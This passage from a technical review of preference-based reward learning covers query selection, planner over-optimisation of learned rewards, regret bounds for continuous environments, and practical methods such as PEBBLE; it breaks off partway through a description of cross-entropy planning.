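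The 2017 method is guaranteed to remove at least 95% as much volume as the best possible questioning strategy if it asks three times as many questions. This guarantee ignores errors from sampling the weights and assumes that the search in step 2 finds the true maximum, which a gradient-based method may not find.

In a driving simulator, designing a single question took 79.2 seconds on average. Bıyık and Sadigh reduced this to about 5.5 seconds by choosing ten questions at a time. Their best version starts from 500,000 random pairs of trajectories and keeps the 200 whose answers are most uncertain. It then repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the less informative one, until ten remain. The time comparison favours the batch version because it drew its random pairs in advance. Batches also need more questions, since the learner cannot use one answer to choose the next question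 in the same batch.

Ten people then each answered 150 batch-selected questions about driving. After 70 questions, the learned reward was good enough for safe and sensible steering at a fixed speed. Most people had similar preferences, as in Sadigh's earlier driving study, but one preferred collisions to leaving the road, and another saw some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed.

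### Questions that a person can answer

The formula in step 2 is flawed because it gives the highest possible score to a question that gives the learner no information. The two expected shares add up to 1, so the smaller one can never exceed one half. Two identical trajectories reach this maximum, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 50% chance for each answer whatever the weights are. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that the closely related expected-volume rule has the same flaw and concluded that the rule works in practice only because the search often stops before it finds the true maximum.

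They replaced it with information gain, which measures how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about $w$:

$$H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\left[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\right]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the weights, because the person might err. For identical trajectories both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is 0. If half the plausible weights strongly favour A and the other half strongly favour B, the gain is almost 1 bit, and the person will find the question easy.

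Information gain learned faster than volume removal in all four simulated environments, including driving, with 100 random sets of weights. Fifteen people in simulations and twelve with a physical robot found information gain's questions easier. In the two tasks where participants also compared the final behaviour, they preferred the behaviour learned with information gain. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separately reports that volume removal often got stuck.

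A comparison between two trajectories can be easy to answer and still show absurd driving. To avoid this, *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) optimises each trajectory for a different plausible reward function, so that each would make sense to someone with those preferences.

El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, met the problem of identical trajectories again with the spring-coupled masses. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain answers favours pairs that barely differ, so they multiply uncertainty by the sum of two distances, one between the two trajectories and one from the pairs already labelled. With 20 random and 20 chosen comparisons, the controller did about as well as one trained on 300, and the simulated judge preferred it from 101 of 200 starting states. The 40 comparisons do not include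 a choice made in every round, when they trained two controllers and kept the one that settled faster in its worst test run. A human judge would have had to make that choice. Their other strategy compares the newest controller with an older one. It deliberately varies the starting states but not the controllers, and they warn that it can get stuck.

### Weighting random plans

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) is a form of repeated short-horizon planning that needs neither a grid nor gradients. At each time step it takes a starting plan, adds random noise to produce $N$ candidate plans (the proposals), and simulates each for $H$ steps. If $\hat J_i$ is the learned return of plan $i$, the plan receives the weight

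$$p_i = \frac{e^{\hat J_i/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\hat J_j/\lambda}}$$

The controller averages the plans with these weights, executes the first action of the average and starts again. The temperature $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weights favour plans with higher learned returns. For three plans with learned returns of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 3 gives weights of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. At a temperature of 0.01, the first plan gets almost all the weight.

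MPPI only needs to simulate plans and score them, so it works with any reward function and with dynamics that change abruptly, such as when a foot hits the ground. It is not guaranteed to find an optimum with a finite number of samples. Because it averages plans, it can also combine two good ones into a bad one, for example when one passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right.

### When harder search lowers the return

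A learned reward contains errors, so a planner that searches for the highest score also favours plans whose scores are too high. Searching harder may therefore not help as it should with an accurate reward. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measures how much damage this does. Bakshi and Bose used the true simulator for planning to rule out errors in the dynamics. They also ran the planner with the hidden reward, which is the benchmark's own reward function, to separate the faults of the learned reward from those of the planner.

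Each run began with a cloned policy, which imitates recorded behaviour. At every time step, MPPI generated 256 noisy variations of its plan, each covering the next 20 steps. The learned reward was a small neural network, which was fitted to the comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model. 10% of the pairs were held back to test its accuracy.

Two of the tasks were HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Hopper, which has one leg. Crowd workers had labelled 2,000 pairs of 200-step clips for each, and their judgements agreed with the hidden return on 73% and 64% of pairs respectively. In the other main tasks, a robot arm had to open a drawer or slide a plate. A simulated judge that agreed with the hidden return 86–88% of the time labelled up to 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips per task. Bakshi and Bose also labelled some of these pairs themselves, without knowing the returns. Of the first 300 drawer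 pairs, the labeller marked 18% as ties and agreed with the hidden return on 97.6% of the rest.

The table gives average hidden returns over 10 to 20 runs, with successful runs in brackets. Gentle search means $\lambda = 3$ and hard search means $\lambda = 0.01$.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy, no planning | Learned reward, gentle search | Learned reward, hard search | Hidden reward, hard search |
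|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 simulated | 898 (10/10) | 707 (18/20) | 504 (11/20) | 1,090 (10/10) |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 (10/10) | 851 (20/20) | 216 (0/20) | 1,090 (10/10) |
| Plate, 500 simulated | 1,111 (10/10) | 950 (20/20) | 436 (15/20) | 1,139 (10/10) |

The clearest case is HalfCheetah, where harder search reduced the return from 480 to 262 with the learned reward but raised it from 884 to 980 with the hidden one. On Hopper, harder search reduced the return even with the hidden reward, from 575 to 396, because the robot often fell over in a way that planning 20 steps ahead could not predict. Most of Hopper's loss relative to the cloned policy therefore comes from the planner.

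More labels solved the problem only on the drawer task. With 2,000 simulated labels, hard search raised the drawer return from 899 to 948 but still cut the plate return from 977 to 319. On another task, opening a window, search helped with every number of labels tested.

The most accurate labels, a set of 300 human judgements, produced the worst result. The reward learned from them predicted 97% of held-out comparisons, but under hard search the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle and never opened the drawer. The cause seems to be the 55 pairs that the labeller could not tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by hidden return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. The result was the same when they left out 55 random pairs, but the drawer never opened when they left out the 55 undecided pairs. The planner chooses among small variations of one plan, so it depends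 on the close comparisons that people find hardest.

### A bound on the planner's own proposals

Bakshi and Bose also worked out when a planner can rely on a learned reward. Fix one state and its $N$ proposals. Let $e_i$ be the learned return of plan $i$ minus its hidden return, in the same units, and let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of these errors across the proposals. Write $w_i = Np_i$, so that $w_i = 1$ for every plan if the planner does not search at all. The distance from no search is

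$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_i - 1)^2}$$

The estimated gain from search is the weighted average of the learned returns minus their plain average, and the actual gain is the same difference in hidden returns. The two gains differ by the average of $(w_i-1)(e_i-\bar e)$, where $\bar e$ is the mean error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$|\text{actual gain} - \text{estimated gain}| \le \sigma_e\, s$$

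An error that is the same for every plan does no harm, since it drops out of $e_i - \bar e$.

Suppose the learned returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and $\sigma_e = 0.5$. The best of 256 plans has an estimated gain of about 2.8 over the average, but $s$ is about 16, so the bound allows an actual loss of up to 5.2. Sharing the weight equally among the best 64 plans gives an estimated gain of 1.27 and an $s$ of 1.73, which guarantees an actual gain of at least 0.4. Under hard search, $s$ grows with the square root of the number of plans while the best score rises much more slowly, so scoring more plans makes the guarantee worse.

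If $\sigma_e$ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the learned returns themselves, no weighting can guarantee a gain. Otherwise the best guarantee comes from replacing the exponential weights with

$$w_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\hat J_i - c}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $c$ makes the weights average 1, and $\lambda$ satisfies $\lambda s = \sigma_e$. Plans below the cut-off $c$ get no weight, and those above it share the weight in proportion to their lead.

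The theorem covers the choice among proposals in one state, but not what happens after the 20-step horizon or the effect of executing an average plan. On the plate task, the choices showed a positive gain over the whole episode, but the return still fell because of effects that the 20-step plans left out.

Held-out accuracy is not a substitute for $\sigma_e$, because the held-out pairs come from recorded behaviour, which varies much more than 256 versions of one plan. The drawer reward learned from 500 labels predicted 88% of held-out comparisons, but its returns had a correlation of 0.07 with the hidden returns across the planner's proposals. The learned Hopper reward had a correlation of 0.08 with the hidden reward on single recorded steps, but 0.66 across the proposals. Search also takes the robot to new states. With the simulated drawer labels, the arm stayed in a corner where the learned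 reward was high but which the recorded data never reached.

### Calibrating the search

The proposed remedy estimates the error where the planner will search. Somebody ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, and $c_{100}$ is the share that the learned reward orders the same way. If the returns are normally distributed, this share implies a correlation of

$$\hat\rho = \sin\left(\pi\left(c_{100} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

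The planner then sets $\sigma_e$ to $\sqrt{1-\hat\rho^2}$ times the standard deviation of the learned returns, and finds the matching temperature at every time step. At 90% agreement, $\sigma_e$ is 0.31 standard deviations and the planner searches fairly hard. At 60%, $\sigma_e$ is 0.95 standard deviations and the planner searches very little, and at 50% or below, it does not search.

When the hidden return ranked the 100 pairs, the arm succeeded in all 150 runs across the three settings in the table. The average returns were 357 on HalfCheetah, 539 on Hopper, 840 and 852 on the drawer with simulated and human labels, and 959 on the plate task. Bakshi and Bose call this the safest remedy they tested, which is fair among planners, but the cloned policy scored higher without planning in every setting except Hopper. With the human drawer labels, the rule never searched. It also searched too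 little on the window task, where search helps.

A deployed robot would not have the hidden return, so a person would have to rank the pairs. One labeller's rankings agreed too well with the reward learned from that labeller's own judgements, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other labeller's rankings, it opened in all 10. Both labellers called about 70% of the pairs ties, so only the clearest pairs counted. Correcting for ties raised the first labeller's result to 10 of 10, but no such correction can reveal a mistake that the labeller and the learned reward share.

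An alternative method trains five rewards from different random starts and subtracts one standard deviation of their scores from the mean. With 500 simulated labels, this raised the return on the drawer task from 504 to 801, but with the human labels it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs. Rewards trained on the same labels tend to have similar errors, and their disagreement understated the actual error by a factor of up to 2.8.

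Labelling trajectories from the planner itself helped most. When Bakshi and Bose used half of the 500 drawer labels for these trajectories, the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. Adding the cautious average of five rewards raised it to 975, which was above the cloned policy's 898 and equal to the return from 2,000 labels on recorded behaviour. These results come from a simulated judge and ten runs. Harder search also lowered the return when the planner used learned dynamics, so the problem is not limited to perfect simulators.

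## What must be assumed to guarantee learning in a continuous environment?

Without a simulator, a robot has to learn its dynamics from experience, and if its states vary continuously, it almost never returns to exactly the same one. Most bounds for finite environments grow with the number of states, so they become infinite in this setting. Dividing the states into a grid makes the bounds finite but no more useful, because the seven-joint arm would have to try its actions in each of $10^{14}$ cells.

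No algorithm can guarantee learning in a continuous environment unless the environment has some regularity. Suppose the hidden reward is 1 on a single millimetre of a 100-kilometre road network and 0 everywhere else. A learner that has checked ten million millimetres without success has ruled out a tenth of the network and has no information about the rest. Guarantees for continuous environments therefore assume that experience in one state is informative about others. Of the usual assumptions, the most restrictive is that transitions and rewards are linear in known features. A more general one is that they are smooth, as defined by a kernel, and the most general is that they belong to a function class of limited complexity.

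### Linear transitions and rewards

In a linear Markov decision process, a known function $\phi(s,a)$ describes each state and action by $d$ numbers, and

$$r(s,a) = \phi(s,a) \cdot \theta, \qquad P(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a) \cdot \mu(s')$$

The learner must learn $\theta$ and $\mu$. One can picture $d$ typical situations, each with its own distribution of next states. If the features describe the taxi's position and turn as 70% of one situation and 30% of another, the next state comes from the same 70/30 mixture of their distributions.

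Value iteration then works without a table. For any value function $V$, the expected value of the next state is $\phi(s,a) \cdot w$, where $w = \int \mu(s')V(s')\,ds'$, so the learner only has to estimate the $d$ entries of $w$ per step by linear regression. A finite table is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair.

The assumption is stronger than its name suggests, because even a system that control engineers call linear generally needs infinitely many features to fit the formula above. In such a system, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, usually plus noise.

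Runzhe Wu and Wen Sun designed an algorithm for linear environments in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*. In each round, the learner proceeds as follows:

1. Fit the reward weights to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Add random noise to the weights, mostly in directions in which the compared trajectories have hardly differed.
3. Work backwards from the last step. At each step, regress the value of the next state on the features, add noise to the result, and limit the estimate where the features are unfamiliar.
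4. Run the best policy for these noisy values once, and the previous round's policy once.
5. Draw pairs of plausible reward weights. Ask for a comparison only if they disagree, on average, by more than a threshold $\epsilon$ about the difference in return between the two trajectories.

The noise replaces the infeasible search over pairs of policies in Pacchiano's algorithm. Noisy weights still define a reward for each step, so the learner can work backwards as in value iteration. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the running time is polynomial in $d$, $H$ and the number of actions, so the states may be continuous but the actions must be finite in number. The learner runs the previous policy for comparison because two trajectories from the same policy become more alike as the policy settles, and comparing them then provides little information.

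After $T$ rounds, the regret is at most of the order of

$$\epsilon T\sqrt{d} + d^3H^{5/2}\gamma\sqrt{T} + d^{17/2}H^{11/2}\gamma^3, \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\kappa + B^2}$$

and the number of comparisons is at most of the order of $d^4\gamma^4/\epsilon^2$. Here $B$ limits the length of the weight vector, and $\kappa$ is again the largest reciprocal slope of the preference curve. Wu and Sun call the trade-off between regret and comparisons near-optimal, which is true of its dependence on $T$. They acknowledge that the other factors may be loose. With five features, ten steps, $B = 10$ and a logistic judge, the last term is about $10^{18}$. Two policies can lose at most 20 per round between them, so the bound is vacuous for the first $10^{16}$ rounds.

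### Leaving the dynamics to another algorithm

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues keep the linear reward but allow any transitions. Their learner draws noisy reward weights in much the same way, then passes them to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, which must return a policy close to the best one for those weights. Ignoring logarithms, the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3T}$, so its dependence on the number of features $d$ falls from $d^3$ to $d^{3/2}$.

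This bound counts only the trajectories that the learner runs for comparison, not the environment steps that the solver uses or the return lost during learning. The proven solvers cited are for finite and linear environments, and in other continuous environments the guarantee depends on a solver that may not exist. The result therefore mainly concerns how many comparisons are needed, given a solver that can handle the dynamics.

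A second version chooses the comparisons by experimental design. Like Pacchiano's algorithm, it uses a matrix that summarises how the compared trajectories differed. The larger the determinant of this matrix, the smaller the region of plausible weights. The learner collects pairs of trajectories without asking the judge, until comparing them all would multiply the determinant by a chosen factor. It then selects pairs one at a time, each time taking the pair that raises the determinant most, until the selection is as informative as the whole batch, and sends the selected pairs to the judge together. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of $T$. With five features of length at most 1, an effective horizon of ten steps and a doubling of the determinant per batch, 10,000 rounds need at most about 90 batches.

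Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard model-free method that lacks the required guarantee, as the solver and generated the preferences from the simulator's own reward. Over ten runs, both versions did about as well as PPO with the true reward. The version with experimental design reached the highest return and used far fewer comparisons. The lower bound on comparisons still applies in the worst case.

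### Smooth functions and kernels

A designer can rarely list features that make an environment linear, but can instead use a kernel $k(z,z')$, which measures how similar two state-action pairs $z$ and $z'$ are, for example by a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as they move apart. Using a kernel is equivalent to using a linear model with infinitely many features, ordered from coarse to fine. The importance of the $j$-th feature, called its eigenvalue, is at most of order $j^{-b}$. The faster the eigenvalues decay, the smoother the model's functions and the further the learner can generalise from each observation.

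Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, assume that rewards and transition probabilities both have this form, with limits on the size of their weights. Their algorithm, PROSTO, repeats five steps:

1. Fit a reward function to the comparisons by logistic regression, with a penalty on complicated functions.
2. Fit the transitions separately. From the recorded steps, estimate the expected value of the next state by a second regression, and add a bonus where there are few similar steps.
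3. Draw two random functions that vary most where the comparisons have left the reward uncertain. Add each to the fitted reward and work backwards through the episode, which gives two sets of action values.
4. Act by choosing the action with the highest value at every step, once with each set and from the same starting state.
5. Ask which trajectory is better, and add the answer and the observed transitions to the data.

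Rewards and transitions require different kinds of exploration. The learner observes every transition, so it can calculate a bonus for each step. But a comparison covers two whole trajectories, and the learner cannot know before the episode which states it will visit. The random functions encourage exploration without that knowledge.

The regret after $K$ episodes grows at most as

$$K^{\,1 - \frac{(b-1)^2}{2b(b+1)}}$$

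multiplied by $\kappa$ and a power of $H$. For $b = 2$, the fraction is $1/12$, so regret grows as $K^{11/12}$, or about $K^{0.917}$, and average regret per episode falls as $K^{-1/12}$. Halving the average therefore takes $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ times as many episodes. With square-root regret it would take four times as many. (Both figures ignore constants and logarithms.) As $b$ grows, the exponent approaches one half.

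Many environments have a $b$ below 2, which makes the bound worse. For the widely used Matérn kernels, $b = 1 + 2\nu/D$, where $\nu$ measures smoothness and $D$ is the number of dimensions of state and action together. The seven-joint arm has 14 dimensions of state and, if each joint has a motor, seven of action, so $D = 21$. With a common choice, $\nu = 2.5$, $b$ is only 1.24, and halving average regret takes about $10^{29}$ times as many episodes. The bound still shows that the average eventually falls to zero, which was new for comparisons under this assumption, but it provides no useful information about learning on an actual arm.

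The slow rate comes from the backward calculation. Its error estimates must hold for every value function it might produce, and the number of distinguishable functions grows very rapidly as $b$ approaches 1. PROSTO uses heavy penalties to keep these functions simple, but the penalties bias the estimates. Methods for numerical rewards can avoid this by dividing the space into small regions and fitting each one separately. This approach fails when the feedback compares whole trajectories, because each judgement covers many regions. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether a better rate is possible.

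They call PROSTO computationally efficient because its running time is polynomial in $K$, but the method they analyse for drawing the random functions takes on the order of $K^{6D}$ operations if $\nu$ is at least 1. In three dimensions, that is $10^{36}$ operations for 100 episodes, so any practical version has to approximate the draws. Their experiments used a synthetic environment with two state dimensions and one action dimension, and standard test functions as rewards. Average regret fell over time and cumulative regret grew more slowly than the predicted rate, but they did not compare PROSTO with another method.

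Smoothness also helps when the reward is known. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) reports lower regret with smoother kernels on a two-dimensional navigation task. Its regret bound allows unbounded states, whereas PROSTO requires states to lie in a box. A kernel's complexity also determines the regret bound for *UBP2* (2026), a planner that learns both dynamics and rewards.

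### General classes of functions

One can also drop kernels and features and assume only that the true transition model and the true preference probabilities belong to given classes of functions. The learner then needs a measure of how far observations at some inputs restrict a function at others. The usual measure is the eluder dimension. A new input $x$ is $\alpha$-independent of earlier inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ if the class contains two functions with

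$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (f_1(x_i) - f_2(x_i))^2} \le \alpha \qquad \text{but} \qquad f_1(x) - f_2(x) \ge \alpha$$

In other words, the two functions nearly agree on everything seen so far and still differ at $x$. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is independent of those before it, at some accuracy no finer than $\alpha$. It is roughly the number of times a learner can fit all the earlier inputs and still be wrong about the next one. For linear functions of $d$ features, it is about $d$, up to a logarithmic factor. In the road network with one rewarding millimetre, it is 100 million, because no millimetre gives information about another.

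Like Pacchiano's, the algorithm in *Human-in-the-loop* eliminates policies that are clearly worse and runs the most uncertain pair of those that remain. It measures uncertainty by how much the functions that fit the data well differ from each other. It fits only the probability that one trajectory beats another, not a reward, and the preference may depend on the whole history. The guarantee requires that some policy beats or ties with every other, which excludes circular preferences without a winner.

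Without a reward, the learner also lacks the state values that such methods normally use to fit transitions. For each state and action, it instead uses the value function on which the plausible transition models disagree most. After $K$ episodes, regret is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{d_PHK\log N_P} + \sqrt{d_TK\log N_T}$$

where $d_P$ and $d_T$ are the eluder dimensions of the transition and preference classes, and $N_P$ and $N_T$ are the numbers of functions needed to approximate each class closely. The number of states does not appear, though for a plain table it returns through $d_P$. In the linear case, a lower bound shows that the result is optimal except for a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ and logarithms. But regret here is a shortfall in the probability of winning, so the algorithm would choose "Safe" in the two-action example. It also has to search through all history-dependent policies,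 which is infeasible.

Wu and Sun avoid that search in a second algorithm, which extends posterior sampling to general classes. Sampling exactly from the posterior is usually impossible for rich classes, so a working version has to approximate it. As with Dueling Posterior Sampling, the guarantee holds on average over environments, and it includes the logarithm of the number of states, so as written it suits very large finite environments better than continuous ones.

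The table gives the leading dependence on the number of rounds $T$, without logarithms.

| Method | Transitions | Judgements | Regret | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised value iteration (Wu and Sun) | Linear | Linear reward | $d^3H^{5/2}\sqrt{(\kappa+B^2)T}$ | Efficient with finitely many actions |
| Randomised exploration (Schlaginhaufen and colleagues) | Any that the solver can handle | Linear reward | $\sqrt{\kappa d^3T}$, excluding the solver | As efficient as the solver |
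| PROSTO | Kernel | Kernel reward | $\kappa H^{5/2}\,T^{1-(b-1)^2/(2b(b+1))}$ | Polynomial, but impractical as analysed |
| Posterior sampling (Wu and Sun) | General class | General reward | Of order $\sqrt{T}$, on average over environments | Needs draws that are usually approximate |
| Optimistic planning (*Human-in-the-loop*) | General class | General preferences | Of order $\sqrt{T}$, in win probability | Infeasible policy search |

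### The price of near-certain judgements

The factor $\kappa$ can outweigh everything else in these bounds, because a small error in the estimated frequency becomes a large error in the return where the preference curve is nearly flat:

$$\text{error in return} \approx \frac{\text{error in preference probability}}{\text{slope of the curve}}$$

If the learner misjudges the frequency by 0.1 percentage points, its estimate of the difference in returns is off by 0.004 when the two trips are equally good, but by 0.4 when their returns differ by 6.

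$\kappa$ grows exponentially with episode length, as *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) also derives. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, $\kappa$ is about 22,000 for ten steps and 485 million for twenty. Under the bound of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, the twenty-step task would need 22,000 times as many rounds for the same average regret.

The algorithm for general classes has the same problem with a logistic curve. Its regret is measured in probabilities, which appears to remove this factor, but the known bound on $d_T$ contains the squared ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its flattest.

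Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, present a method for one-step problems, in which a language model gives a single answer to each prompt. The number of comparisons it needs grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the range of rewards, which answers a question that earlier researchers had left open. If every new answer is compared with a poor one, it always wins, and the judge's verdict does not show whether it could be better. The learner therefore tries to beat a fixed opponent for a while, then adopts the resulting policy as its next opponent. As the opponent improves, the comparisons become closer and more informative. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also follows this approach.

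Chance limits how far the idea extends to longer tasks. Two runs of "Risky" use the same policy, but 42% of the time one taxi finds the crossing open and the other has to wait. Their returns then differ by 6, so the passenger's choice is almost certain again.

### Hidden states and inexact dynamics

All these guarantees assume that the learner observes the state. A taxi that observes the traffic but not the bridge has to infer whether the bridge is open. Its belief assigns a probability to each hidden state, so beliefs vary continuously even when there are only a few hidden states. To update its belief, the taxi needs a transition model and a model of what it observes in each state. If it has learned these models from data, each update adds a small error.

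Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, worked out when such errors stay under control. Let $o_P$ be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two hidden states under the same action, and $o_O$ the smallest overlap between their distributions of observations. An overlap of 1 means that the distributions are identical, and 0 means that they share nothing. The condition is

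$$m = (1 - o_P)(4 - 3o_O) < 1$$

The expected error in the belief is then at most $1/(1-m)$ times the error that a single update can add. With $o_P = 0.8$ and $o_O = 0.5$, for example, $m$ is 0.5, so the expected error is at most twice that of a single update, however long the trip. The condition requires the influence of past states to fade quickly. It always fails if some action leads deterministically from two different hidden states to two different results, because $o_P$ is then 0. Many robots come close to this case, and Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition is conservative for nearly deterministic environments.

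They then fit a linear reward to $N$ stored comparisons, using the approximate beliefs. Ignoring constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the length of the trajectories, the error in the reward weights is at most

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}} + \frac{\varepsilon_b}{\rho\sqrt{\zeta}} + \sqrt{\zeta}$$

Here $\varepsilon_b$ limits the average belief error, $\rho$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve, and $\zeta$ is a constant that stabilises the estimate. Only the first term shrinks as comparisons accumulate. With the chosen $\zeta$, the other two are of the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon_b}$, so halving this remaining error requires beliefs four times as accurate. Once $N$ reaches the order of $1/\varepsilon_b$, further comparisons help little, and improving the learner's dynamics would help more. Experiments on synthetic data agreed with this pattern.

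The theorem also assumes that the true dynamics belong to the family the learner fits, that the learned parameters are already close to the true ones, and that the comparisons are independent and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The judge must score a trip by what an ideal observer would infer from the observations, not by what actually happened. A passenger who can see the bridge for herself violates this assumption. The theorem bounds the error in the reward, not the regret of a policy. Zolnouri and Cayci compare exact and approximate beliefs along the same recorded actions, but a taxi that acts on mistaken beliefs will take different turns and may reach states that the recordings don't contain.

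## How do working systems learn continuous control when dynamics are unknown?

The guarantees for continuous environments depend on known features, smooth kernels or a computationally intractable policy search. Most practical systems give up these guarantees and use neural networks, whose errors nobody can bound in advance. Model-free systems directly estimate how much learned reward follows each action, while model-based systems plan with a dynamics model fitted to their experience.

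### Small steps from a few comparisons

Most early methods for continuous control needed a transition model, either given or estimated. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, removed that requirement. Their learner repeats four steps:

1. Fit a reward to the comparisons so far. The reward is a weighted sum of features, each of which peaks at a point that the learner has already visited.
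2. Estimate the action value $Q(s,a)$, the learned return that follows if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then keeps to its current policy. A least-squares fit chooses $Q$ so that, over all recorded transitions from $s$ to $s'$,
$$Q(s,a) \approx \hat r(s) + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$
Here $a'$ is an action that the current policy would take in $s'$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.98.
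3. Shift the policy towards actions with higher values, but only by a limited amount:
$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\eta}$$
4. Run the new policy ten times, ask the judge to compare a promising new trajectory with the best one so far, and return to step 1.

The constant $\eta$ follows from a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. If one action is worth 1 more than another, the update multiplies its odds relative to the other by 2.7 when $\eta = 1$ and by 1.2 when $\eta = 5$. A policy that switched immediately to the action that looked best would soon produce ten nearly identical trajectories, and comparing them would provide little information.

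One test was the acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing its tip upward. After 15 rounds, with 16 comparisons and at most 75,000 environment steps, the median score was −211, compared with −385 for the earlier method by Wirth and Fürnkranz. The simulator's scoring rule supplied the comparisons. A random policy rarely succeeds on this task, so Wirth and colleagues made sure that every run produced a usable comparison within its first three rounds.

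### A reward that keeps changing

The 2016 method needs features that cover the relevant states, and it used 700 for a single swinging pendulum. Christiano and colleagues avoided this in 2017 by training a neural network to predict the reward. They improved the policy with policy gradients, where the learner runs its current policy, scores each step with the learned reward, and raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. It then discards those trajectories and collects new ones. Such methods are called on-policy because they learn only from the current policy's trajectories, while off-policy methods also reuse older experience.

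The robot needed a great deal of experience, although the judge saw less than 1% of it. Discarding old trajectories wastes data, but it protects the learner from a reward that changes during training.

Suppose a robot arm has pulled a drawer handle sideways 90 times, and each attempt received a learned reward of +2. New comparisons then change the reward to −1, and the arm makes ten more attempts. If the learner stores each attempt with its original reward, a least-squares estimate of the action's value is (90 × 2 − 10 × 1)/100 = 1.7, so the policy keeps pulling sideways. The estimate would reach zero only after 180 attempts under the new reward. Until then, the error also raises the estimated value of every action that leads to the handle.

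*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solved this by relabelling every stored transition with a new reward whenever the reward network changes. All 100 attempts now count as −1, and the correction requires no new environment steps or preference comparisons. The 2016 method had also recalculated its rewards before each least-squares fit. PEBBLE made the idea work with neural networks and soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that also rewards the policy for varying its actions.

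Relabelling corrects only the reward in the value equation. The other term, $Q(s',a')$, still comes from a network trained on the old rewards, and this network needs further training on the new ones. PEBBLE therefore collects comparisons in occasional sessions and updates the policy and values many times between them.

The learner also explores before it asks for any preferences. A robot with a random policy twitches, and a person can hardly say which of two twitches is better. At first, the learner therefore rewards itself for reaching states far from those it has stored, measured by the distance to the $k$-th nearest stored state. This makes the first clips the judge sees more varied and coherent. Lee and colleagues reported that the method outperformed earlier preference-based methods on simulated walking and manipulation. They also used human feedback to teach behaviours for which a reward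 is hard to write.

### Fewer labels for each task

A reward network has to learn from comparisons both how to represent a robot's movements and which movements are good. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues separated these jobs in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024). Their network first learns to represent states and actions by predicting what comes next in unlabelled experience, and the reward then builds on that representation. On three simulated walking and running tasks, their method performed as well with 50 comparisons as existing methods did with 500. The learner uses its predictions only to shape the reward, and the policy remains model-free.

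*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) needs no human comparisons on the new task. It uses 100 human comparisons from each of a few related tasks, usually three, to learn a shared reward and a compact description of how the two clips in each pair differ. On the new task, the learner matches pairs of new clips to labelled pairs that differ in similar ways and copies their labels. It gives copied labels less weight when the matches disagree or when the new pair is unlike anything in the labelled data. PEBBLE then trains the policy, starting from the shared reward.

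Across seven manipulation tasks and one walking task, with five runs per setting, the system matched or beat both PEBBLE-style learning from scripted comparisons and SAC trained on the true reward. When the labelled tasks used a different robot, performance fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points. The advantage over SAC mainly shows the value of a head start, since SAC had to learn from scratch. According to the abstract, the system also matches methods trained with real human feedback, but the strong preference-based baseline got its labels from the simulator's reward. The only baseline with human labels on the new task had 100 of them and performed poorly throughout.

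Copied labels can transfer only preferences that the tasks share, such as a preference for direct movements. If one user wanted the door open and the next user wanted it closed in the same environment, both would get the same policy, because the method never collects the new user's preferences.

### Planning with learned dynamics

A robot that can predict the results of its actions can try them out in imagination. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, first let the robot explore without any reward and train a neural network to predict how each action changes the state. The robot then plans with the cross-entropy method:

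1. Draw many action sequences from a normal distribution.
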